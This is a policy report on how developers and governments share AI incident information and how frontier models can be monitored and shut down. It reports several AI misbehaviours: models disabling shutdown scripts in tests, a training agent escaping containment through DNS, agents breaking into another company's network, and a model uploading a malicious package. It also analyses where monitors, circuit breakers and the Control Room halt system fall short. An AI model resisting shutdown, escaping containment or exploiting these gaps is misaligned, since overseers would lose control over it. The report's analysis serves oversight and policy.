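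Outside evaluators who get more access can't necessarily show others what they found. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, evaluators saw much more internal material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Another government would therefore have to decide how far to trust METR.

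### False alarms and the speed of a warning

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a developer's models handle ten million sessions a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. That gives about 10,000 false alerts a day. If ten of the day's sessions involve a serious breach and the detector catches nine, only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine.

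Staff would have to review the alerts to find the nine genuine ones. At half an hour per alert, reviewing them all would take about 5,000 hours a day, which requires some 208 people on duty at any time and nearly 900 full-time staff. With ten people on duty, the company could check 480 alerts a day. If they chose alerts at random, they would have roughly a one in twenty chance of checking any particular genuine alert on the day it came in.

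Developers therefore add a second AI reviewer. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the false alerts and passed on eight of the nine real ones, staff would receive about 108 alerts a day, which two or three people on duty could handle, but two of the ten breaches would never reach a person. Filtering out that many false alerts also depends on the two systems making different mistakes, and two models from the same developer may well share some.

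Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts in stages. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes each, that review would have taken one person about 770 working years. The flagged transcripts led to only four incidents, though the flags were not strictly false alarms, because the scan was meant to detect internet access rather than misconduct.

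No government would want raw alerts from another country's laboratories. Someone would first need to confirm that the event was real, work out which systems it affected and sign the warning. A detector may react in seconds, but the time these steps take determines whether another government hears within the hour or the following week.

### What states could write into an agreement

An agreement could require each developer to monitor its most capable models, keep the transcripts for a fixed period and have staff on duty to review serious alerts. It could also require an institute to test each new model and tie the result to a hash of the weights. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) calls for such institutes to have formal crisis-response mandates in advance, because governments respond better to a crisis when the expertise and monitoring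 already exist. An institute with its own analysts could at least question a developer's account of an incident.

Monitoring cannot give a rival state a reason to believe reports that a company's models are behaving well. Daily hashes of the transcripts would let investigators check later that nobody had altered them, but would not reveal an agent whose sessions were never recorded. A limit on the number of alerts would make matters worse, because a company could meet it by making its detector less sensitive.

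Unannounced drills would be more informative. Inspectors could plant harmless imitation incidents in a developer's systems and record how many the staff reported and how quickly. Rivals could exchange these figures without exposing weights or customers' data. The imitations would have to be realistic, because a frontier model used as a monitor might identify them as fake.

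## Moving information from developers to governments and between governments

Developers hold the records that monitoring produces, and the law requires them to share some of this information in incident reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large American developers, describes these reports as one-way messages from a company to an authority after the event. They leave out most of what a government would like to know. In an issue brief, the Forum (2026) describes a less formal, voluntary kind of sharing, in which a developer briefs officials on a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

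As information passes from a developer to its government and then to other governments, each sender removes some detail, and the amount depends mostly on who else could use it. Suppose a developer's staff find a prompt that gets their model to give usable advice on growing a dangerous virus. Their own government needs the exact prompt and the model's answers to judge how bad the problem is. An ally needs enough detail to test the models that its own citizens use. A rival state would benefit from a warning that this type of attack works and a harmless way to test for it, but nobody would send it the model's answers.

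### What helps safety and what helps a competitor

| Information | Value for safety | Value to a competitor or attacker | How far it can usually go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | High | Low, with some exceptions | Rivals |
| Security flaws | High | High until someone fixes them, then low | Allies before the fix, rivals after it |
| Threat intelligence (who is attacking models, and how) | High | Low for a competitor, high for the attacker | Allies, because a rival may be the suspect |
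| Incident reports | High | Moderate, because they reveal how a developer works | Own government; summaries to allies |
| Test results for a named model | High | High before release, lower afterwards | Own government and perhaps one close ally |
| Full transcripts and research records | High for an investigator | Very high | Seldom beyond the developer |

The grades are rough, but they explain why governments usually begin by sharing test methods. A recipient can run a method on its own models without sharing the results. It can also judge the method by using it, but it has to take another country's test result largely on trust.

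A test result is also hard to interpret without knowing the method. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a hacking task at each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report 10 per cent, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Two institutes that exchanged only these scores might conclude that one of them had tested a far more dangerous system. To compare results, they would need to agree on the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and whether the developer's safeguards were on.

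Test methods can also be sensitive. If the questions get into a developer's training data, scores will overstate the model's ability. A model that can solve 30 per cent of a set of tasks without help, but has memorised the answers to half of them, will score 65 per cent. Questions about weapons may be dangerous to share, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model are useful to companies that sell models. Institutes can avoid much of this risk by sharing the procedure and a few sample questions while each writes its own private set.

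### Between developers

The most developed arrangement is among companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had a mandate from its launch in July 2023 to set up trusted ways of sharing information. It then spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what they could exchange, and all the members signed the agreement in March 2025. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

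The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information to share. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, acting autonomously or helping with biological weapons.

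Jailbreaks are a sensible place to start sharing information, because one that works on a company's model often works on its competitors' models too. The company that finds one can share the prompt without revealing its training methods or its customers' names. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The Forum is assessing its own members, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had withheld its most embarrassing findings.

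The membership is also narrow. It includes neither Chinese developers nor Hugging Face, the company that most needed a warning in July 2026. A forum for developers can spread news of a flaw among its members, but it is less useful to the companies that their agents attack.

### From a developer to its own government

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar voluntary arrangements. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave the developers their findings before publishing reports.

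Some of the most useful information has gone from governments back to developers. In 2025 the US institute found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says an attacker who combined them could take control of the agent's computer session about half the time. It fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Such arrangements give developers free expert testing, which is a better reason to take part than goodwill.

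The White House has since added a more formal process, a testing framework that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Companies may submit an advanced model for government tests up to 30 days before its public release. That is enough time for a government to warn the developer, but it leaves little time to inform anyone else. An ally that waited for a published summary would get it after the release if the summary took as long as METR's on Mythos 5.2.

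The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, concerns controls inside the companies. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes his AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

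- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

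The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that by 31 December 2026 they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they plan to introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date.

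These dates are easier to meet than they seem because, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December timetable by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before the auditor had examined any models. The accord is also voluntary. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

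For information-sharing, the larger gap is that the reports go to the company's own directors, and the accord as Mascellino describes it creates no regulatory requirement to send them to a government. The accord could still help indirectly. If a government later made reporting compulsory, companies would already have a team, an auditor and written findings, and the government could ask for copies of the findings. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might make companies' findings easier to compare.

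### From one government to its allies

Access agreements normally protect a developer's confidential material, so an institute that wants to share what it has learned with another government has to ask the developer for permission or write a version without the developer's secrets. Intelligence agencies follow a similar rule, under which the agency that supplied the information decides who else may see it. An ally therefore tends to get a general description of a flaw, a recommended test and perhaps a private briefing.

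The main forum is the international network of AI safety institutes. Ten members founded it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's joint tests fit the pattern in the table. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so every institute could run it without needing confidential information from a developer. The third, in 2025, examined AI agents and focused on testing methods rather than particular models' scores. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

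These exercises have made it easier for institutes to understand each other's results, but the institutes still do not routinely share findings about unreleased models. Most members have no frontier developer in their country, so they have little confidential information to exchange. They can contribute in other ways, such as by testing models in languages that American laboratories neglect and reporting damage in their own countries.

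Chatham House thinks the network should have a larger role because its institutes already work together on evaluations and have agreements with developers that other bodies lack. It suggests building on groups whose members already trust each other with intelligence, such as the "Five Eyes" alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This would speed up the exchange of sensitive results, but it would leave out Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. For sharing beyond such groups, Chatham House recommends that companies release material with no security or competitive implications, such as methods for explaining a model's behaviour. They could use the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which companies publish answers to a common set of questions. However, a government worried about a particular model would learn little from this material.

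### From allies to rivals

Washington and Beijing are starting with methods too. On 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of their new AI dialogue that the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported. He also wanted to exchange practices for keeping humans in command of the technology, and hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. (The incident channel is a separate part of it.)

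Bessent was describing an American expectation nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. After the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. An agreement on guardrails may well involve testing, but it does not commit either country to share a test.

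Relations between the United States and China are poor. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training their own models on the output of American ones. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. China called the accusation groundless. It has also objected to safety measures that might stop it from catching up.

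The dispute over distillation affects what the two governments can exchange. Safety-test transcripts consist of a frontier model's output, so an American official who sent thousands of them to Beijing would be supplying a small amount of the material that Washington accuses Chinese companies of taking. Descriptions of the tests carry much less of this risk.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, tells Lim and Kok that the arrangement leaves out private companies. Their absence matters for testing practices because the companies developed many of them. Officials could exchange published guidelines alone, but they would need the companies' engineers to explain why a test gives misleading results.

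Both countries could run the same tests on the same open-weight model and compare scores. Neither would reveal anything about its unreleased models, and any difference in their scores would expose a difference in method. The network of institutes did essentially this with Llama. The two countries could later run the agreed tests on their own private models and decide separately whether to share anything about the results.

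Sharing information about security flaws needs more caution. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. An American developer that warns a Chinese company about a flaw should therefore expect the Chinese government to learn of the flaw, possibly before the company has fixed it. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. It would be safer to fix the problem first where possible, or to warn all affected parties at the same time.

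### Why companies and officials hold back

The objection companies raise most readily is that reporting could expose trade secrets. This is partly justified, since a report on how an agent escaped may describe the design of the developer's training system. In the United States, officials who unlawfully disclose trade secrets can lose their jobs and face prosecution, which gives companies some protection when they report to their own government. That protection weakens once the information goes abroad. Recipients can reduce the risk by asking only for the type of failure, the controls that did not work and the fix, which will usually help another developer more than a diagram of the system would.

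Companies also worry that sharing information could breach competition law. Competitors that exchange commercial plans may be forming a cartel, and the test results for an unreleased model can reveal when it will go on sale and how good it will be. The US competition authorities stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause a problem, and sharing jailbreaks and attack methods is fairly similar. An agreement among developers to delay their models would be much harder to defend, even on safety grounds, unless a government ordered or approved it. Companies can reduce the legal risk of sharing test results by sending them to an institute that passes on only a warning or an average.

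A company may also fear that its own report will be used as evidence against it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer legal protections to encourage responsible sharing, with good reason, since lawyers ordinarily advise clients not to volunteer damaging facts. But full immunity would let a company escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it. A narrower rule could bar courts from using the report as evidence while still letting victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

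Classification restricts what governments, rather than companies, can share. According to Goryachev, the threshold in the White House's testing framework is classified. Secrecy makes sense if the threshold reveals which attacks the government fears, but an allied institute that doesn't know the threshold cannot tell what passing the test means. Intelligence agencies often deal with this problem by including a less secret version of a report that recipients can detach and circulate. For AI, this version might name the kind of danger and the recommended precaution but leave out the experiment that led to the warning.

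### Staff who speak to outsiders

Much of this information depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of the violations.

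The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, they also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

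An outsider cannot tell which account is right without seeing the policies and the messages. A company needs to control information that would help someone attack its systems. But other employees know only that colleagues who dealt with an outside evaluator lost their jobs, and that one was told it was because he had communicated with the evaluator. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, these employees may well tell the next evaluator less.

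The law gives such employees limited protection. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the gravest risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with power to investigate. METR is a private organisation, so the law probably does not protect conversations with it. A contract between developer and evaluator could protect them by listing the subjects staff may discuss and forbidding punishment for discussing them in good faith. The evaluator should also be able to interview people without their managers present.

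### Checking whether a report is complete

An authority that receives a report needs to know what the company left out. An auditor can check the report against the company's internal logs. The prospect of an outside review may also help companies find what they missed. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth case of unauthorised access while gathering material for METR. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. A regulator could weaken that incentive by approving the auditors, requiring companies to change them every few years and receiving the findings directly.

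Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that are missing from the logs or were deliberately left out of a report. They are most useful when the authority they report to has technical staff who can ask for the right records. A single accusation may be mistaken or malicious, and a small team may have nobody willing to make one.

Comparing separate sources can also give an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, while victims and outside researchers independently find 25 involving the same developer's models. Ten appear on both lists, so the developer reported 40 per cent of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100. The two lists together contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 remain unreported.

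Ecologists use this method to count animals, but AI incidents fit its assumptions less well. Spectacular cases are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Someone also has to recognise that two reports describe the same event, which took OpenAI and Hugging Face days in July. To match reports, an authority would need exact times, addresses and account names from both sides, but companies prefer to remove such details before sending a report.

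### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

A 1974 crash showed American aviation the danger of keeping a warning inside one company. A United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport had misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

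The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives over 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. Because reporting is voluntary, these figures don't measure how often mistakes happen.

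Information-sharing in cybersecurity has had more mixed results. A 2015 US law protected companies from certain lawsuits and from competition law when they shared signs of an attack, provided they first removed irrelevant personal information. The government also built an automated system to distribute the warnings. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that warnings shared through the system had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Officials attributed much of the fall to the loss of one large contributor. The legal protection lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress failed to renew it in time.

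An AI reporting scheme could copy aviation's separation between the body that collects reports and the one that punishes, but anonymity would be much harder to provide. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Most experts would recognise a report about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board even if it didn't name OpenAI. The collecting body might therefore have to withhold details for several months or combine several incidents into one lesson. The scheme would also depend on every contributor, because the others could not fill the gap if OpenAI or Google stopped reporting.

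## Building a way to shut a model down

A government that receives a warning will want somebody to stop the system. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, tells Hall that a factory can have one big switch that shuts off all its machines, but such a switch for AI is still more of an aspiration. Each running copy of a frontier model depends on accounts, software, cables, chips and electricity, which often belong to different companies.

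### Six places to stop a model

Feldgoise and colleagues call these places "intervention levels" and point out that the party able to act at a given level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The table lists six of these levels. Its times are measured from the decision to act and are rough estimates, except for the 35-second figure, which OpenAI has published.

| Level | Who controls it | Action | Likely time | Collateral damage | What it cannot reach |
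|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's account | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Suspend the account and cancel its keys | Seconds to minutes | One customer, including innocent colleagues | New accounts; software the model has already written |
| Harness (the software that lets an agent act) | The firm or user running the agent | Remove the agent's tools and passwords | Seconds to minutes | The agent's other tasks, perhaps half finished | Programs the agent has already started elsewhere |
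| Model service | Developer or cloud company | Refuse requests from one job, or for a whole model | 35 seconds for OpenAI's research jobs; perhaps minutes to hours for a public service | Anything from one job to every customer | Copies on other people's machines |
| Network | Internet providers, cloud companies, the organisation under attack | Block addresses or disconnect a site | Minutes for one known address; days if many providers must act | Others who share the address or cable | An agent that moves; work that needs no connection |
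| Chip | Data-centre operator; in some proposals, whoever holds a remote key | Disconnect the chip or refuse it permission to run | Minutes by hand; for a remote key, the interval between permissions | Other work on the same chips | Chips in unknown places, unless they need the key |
| Data centre and its power | Site owner, electricity company | Switch off the servers or the whole site | Minutes to hours | Every customer of the site | Copies elsewhere |

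The actions in the upper rows are quick and do little damage, but they work only while the model is on servers that a cooperative company controls. An operator can cut the power to any model if somebody knows which building it is in. Cutting only the grid supply may not stop a data centre, because large sites have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more. Nearby homes could lose power while the servers kept running.

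Stopping an AI agent suddenly can cause damage. If the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, some may be left in the old system and some in the new. Chemical engineers plan for sudden stops by defining a safe state in advance, such as which valves should be open and which closed. The AI equivalent would be a harness that completes or reverses the current step, saves a log and then withdraws the agent's access.

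The harness must be able to shut the model down without the model's cooperation, because some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled a shutdown script despite very clear instructions to allow it. The agent must therefore not hold any password that could change or disable the shutdown mechanism.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is often enough, without shutting down the model. For example, if a customer asks for help growing a dangerous virus, a classifier can withhold the reply and still let the customer ask about something else. OpenAI also uses a circuit breaker on its own staff's work. Employees who use Codex, its programming tool, must normally turn on Auto-Review, which sends potentially dangerous actions back to the user, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞,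 2026).

Circuit breakers suit dangers that are common and easy to recognise. They work less well against an agent that keeps trying to get past them. If a breaker catches 95 per cent of attempts to leave a sandbox and an agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If the third blocked attempt shut the job down, the agent would have at most three attempts to get out, and its chance of success would fall to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to make repeated blocks trigger a shutdown.

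### How OpenAI halts a research job

OpenAI has published more about its shutdown mechanism than most developers have. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that this is because OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet reliably prevent harm.

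The halt system for research is called Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training or under test.
2. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or, when the risk is high enough, pauses the job itself by sending the job's ID to Control Room.
3. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
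4. The next time the job asks the model for output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the job's permission and refuses.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of rechecking each one. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. Because the check happens in the inference engine, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. This matters for very large jobs, such as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, because nobody could stop that many individually.

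Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engine refuses all requests from frontier research jobs until Control Room is working again. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it. But an ordinary fault, or an attacker who only wants to cause disruption, could halt all of the company's frontier research. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a laboratory, but it would be harder to accept for a service that hospitals use.

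### What the 35 seconds leave out

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do. Those earlier steps made up most of the delay in a case on 20 September.

An agent in training was working on a research question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. DNS passes a lookup to a server that the name's owner controls, so a sender can put a question in the name and receive an answer in the reply. The agent used DNS this way to consult an outside chatbot.

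The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. If the automatic shutdown had worked within 35 seconds of the alert, the job would have ended in under 16 minutes.

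OpenAI's staff rules also allow a much longer delay than 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had the 30 minutes already described to show that the alarm was false, so a job could run for an hour before anyone had to pause it. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic for jobs in which a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it watches.

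The figure also applies only to research jobs. ChatGPT and the company's other public services run on a separate, more centralised system, which 凤凰网 says has its own procedures for withdrawing a model. Models that OpenAI's staff use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so a delay in stopping them could matter more than it would in a sealed research environment.

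Control Room also stops only the model's output. It does not stop a program that an agent has already started on another computer or cancel a password the agent has copied. In 35 seconds, an agent writing 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 tokens, enough for dozens of short commands.

### Containment tests and the September pause

The speed of a shutdown matters less when a model is well contained. OpenAI now trains its frontier models behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what each model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers.

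OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these tests found, among other things, ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for agents to communicate across supposedly isolated tasks. But a test by today's strongest model gives limited assurance about the next one, which may be better at escaping.

After the DNS escape, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models with tools and paused their training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October. Staff investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with further work on alignment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the attack on Hugging Face had proved insufficient.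 In the first pause, announced in August, the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Control Room can halt one job in seconds, whereas the September pause kept a whole class of work from restarting until staff had repaired the environment. The pause shows that a leading developer will interrupt expensive research for eleven days. But OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its public interface for developers running throughout, so the pause is little evidence of whether the company would withdraw a popular product. Michael Vermeer of RAND doubts that companies would. He tells Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would disrupt a company's operations and weaken its competitive position.

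### Switching chips off remotely

All the shutdown methods described so far need a cooperative company or a known location. A remote switch inside the chip might work without either. Nitzberg suggests that every data-centre chip could require a regular "keep-alive" message, perhaps once a minute, and stop working if it did not arrive.

The chip would contain a key for checking signatures. An authority would sign a short message identifying the chip and giving an expiry time, and the chip's protected software would verify the signature and let the chip keep working until then. The authority would stop the chip by not sending the next message. If it sent messages only to chips on a registry, smuggled chips would also stop, wherever they were.

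The interval between messages is hard to choose. With a one-minute interval, a two-minute network fault could stop every AI chip in a hospital's data centre, while a one-month interval could give an out-of-control agent weeks to act. A compromise might be to set a long interval for chips in monitored sites and a short one for the rest, although the chips that most need a short interval are those whose location is unknown.

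Governments would also have to agree on who signs. If every message needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, either could keep a dangerous system running by continuing to sign. China has already objected to the possibility of American chips being disabled remotely. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia's objection is serious, because anyone who stole the signing key or blocked the messages could threaten every chip that relied on them.

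Existing chips would remain a problem even if the governments agreed. Suppose the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had the feature. After two years, a quarter of the stock would still lack it. If there are a few million AI chips now, that quarter would be those same few million. A model with a trillion weights can run on about 25 chips.

### What still works in four cases

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different kinds of incident need different kill switches. As the four cases below show, fewer switches are available as the developer loses control of copies of the model.

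| Level | Customer misuses a hosted model | Agent misbehaves in its developer's data centre | Stolen weights run abroad | Open-weight model with many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Works | Works for the agent's own credentials | No | Only at companies that host the model |
| Harness | Works if its operator cooperates | Works | No | Only where its operator cooperates |
| Model service | Works | Works | No | Only at companies that host the model |
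| Network | Works for known addresses | Works | Partly | One copy at a time |
| Chip | Works, but rarely necessary | Works | Only with the operator's help or a remote key | One site at a time, or with a remote key |
| Data centre and power | Much too broad | Works as a last step | Only with local help | One site at a time |

#### A customer misuses a hosted model

If a criminal pays for access to a frontier model and uses it to break into companies, the developer can suspend the account and cut off that access within minutes. The criminal may open another account, so the developer has to look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar requests. OpenAI uses AI agents and people for these searches. The developer can also block the criminal's network addresses or refuse requests from a particular harness.

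There is rarely a reason to withdraw the whole model, which would cut off every other customer, as happened in June when Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. After losing access, the criminal still has any attack software the model has already written and can switch to another developer's model, so the victims still need to repair their systems and other developers need a warning.

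#### An agent misbehaves inside its developer's data centre

In this case every level works, and the developer controls most of them. Even so, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI shut its agents down in July only after they had broken into another company's network. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time but did not recognise that it needed to.

Staff should first halt the model's output and disconnect the affected machines from the network, but leave them switched on so that investigators can examine their memory. They should then cancel every password and key that the agents could have read, and only afterwards rebuild the machines and restart work. Otherwise the next group of agents may use what the last one left behind, as happened on 19 July.

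Some of a model's effects can also continue outside the data centre after it is shut down. Anthropic has disclosed that one of its models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a security test. Stopping that model would not have removed the package. In simulations, OpenAI has produced malicious instructions that spread like a computer worm. An agent that reads them includes them in its own output, where other agents may read and repeat them. OpenAI has seen no effect outside its simulations, but if such instructions spread further, responders would have to stop them in other companies' agents as well.

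#### Stolen weights run abroad

The developer's best chance to act is during the theft. The two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At that speed, a thief could copy only 0.2 per cent of the file in 35 seconds. But Control Room would not interrupt the transfer, because copying the file requires no output from the model. Somebody would have to cut the network connection, or the developer would have to limit outgoing traffic beforehand.

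Once the copy is complete, the thief can run the model without the developer's accounts or servers. This takes about 25 chips, which draw about 35 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 30 American homes. Satellites and electricity records would not reveal a site that small.

The options for shutting down a stolen model depend on who has the weights. If a criminal is running it on rented chips, the cloud company can cut off access within minutes once it knows which customer to disconnect. If the criminal owns the chips, the local police have to find them. If a government has the weights, outsiders can switch the model off only with that government's consent or by attacking its territory. Even after a shutdown, nobody can be sure that the thief has no other copies. Victims can block the model's known network addresses and repair the flaws it is exploiting, which may limit the damage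 while it keeps running.

#### An open-weight model has many copies

Nobody can shut down an open-weight model everywhere, because nobody knows where all the copies are, and anyone with a surviving copy can make more. If the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each copy, their chance of stopping all of 100 copies is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With 1,000 copies, it is about 1 in 23,000.

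But an emergency may not require the authorities to stop every copy. If one agent is attacking a power company from rented servers, they can stop that agent through its cloud provider. Websites such as Hugging Face can also remove the model, which would slow its spread and make it harder for people with little technical skill to get. Only the decision whether to publish the weights covers all future copies, and the developer has to make it before anyone knows how people will use the model. A remote switch in chips could stop every copy after release only if it could distinguish a forbidden model from other work, or if a government were willing to stop every chip that might be running one.

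### Last resorts

Vermeer believes that local stops could have been enough for the incidents so far. His RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines a much worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and poses an immediate, catastrophic threat. He considers three measures that one country could in principle take quickly by itself: shutting down the global internet, setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to damage electronics, and releasing specialised AI against the rogue system.

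Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found none of the three reliable. All of them face large technical uncertainties and practical obstacles, and could cause catastrophic collateral damage. The risks include nuclear retaliation.

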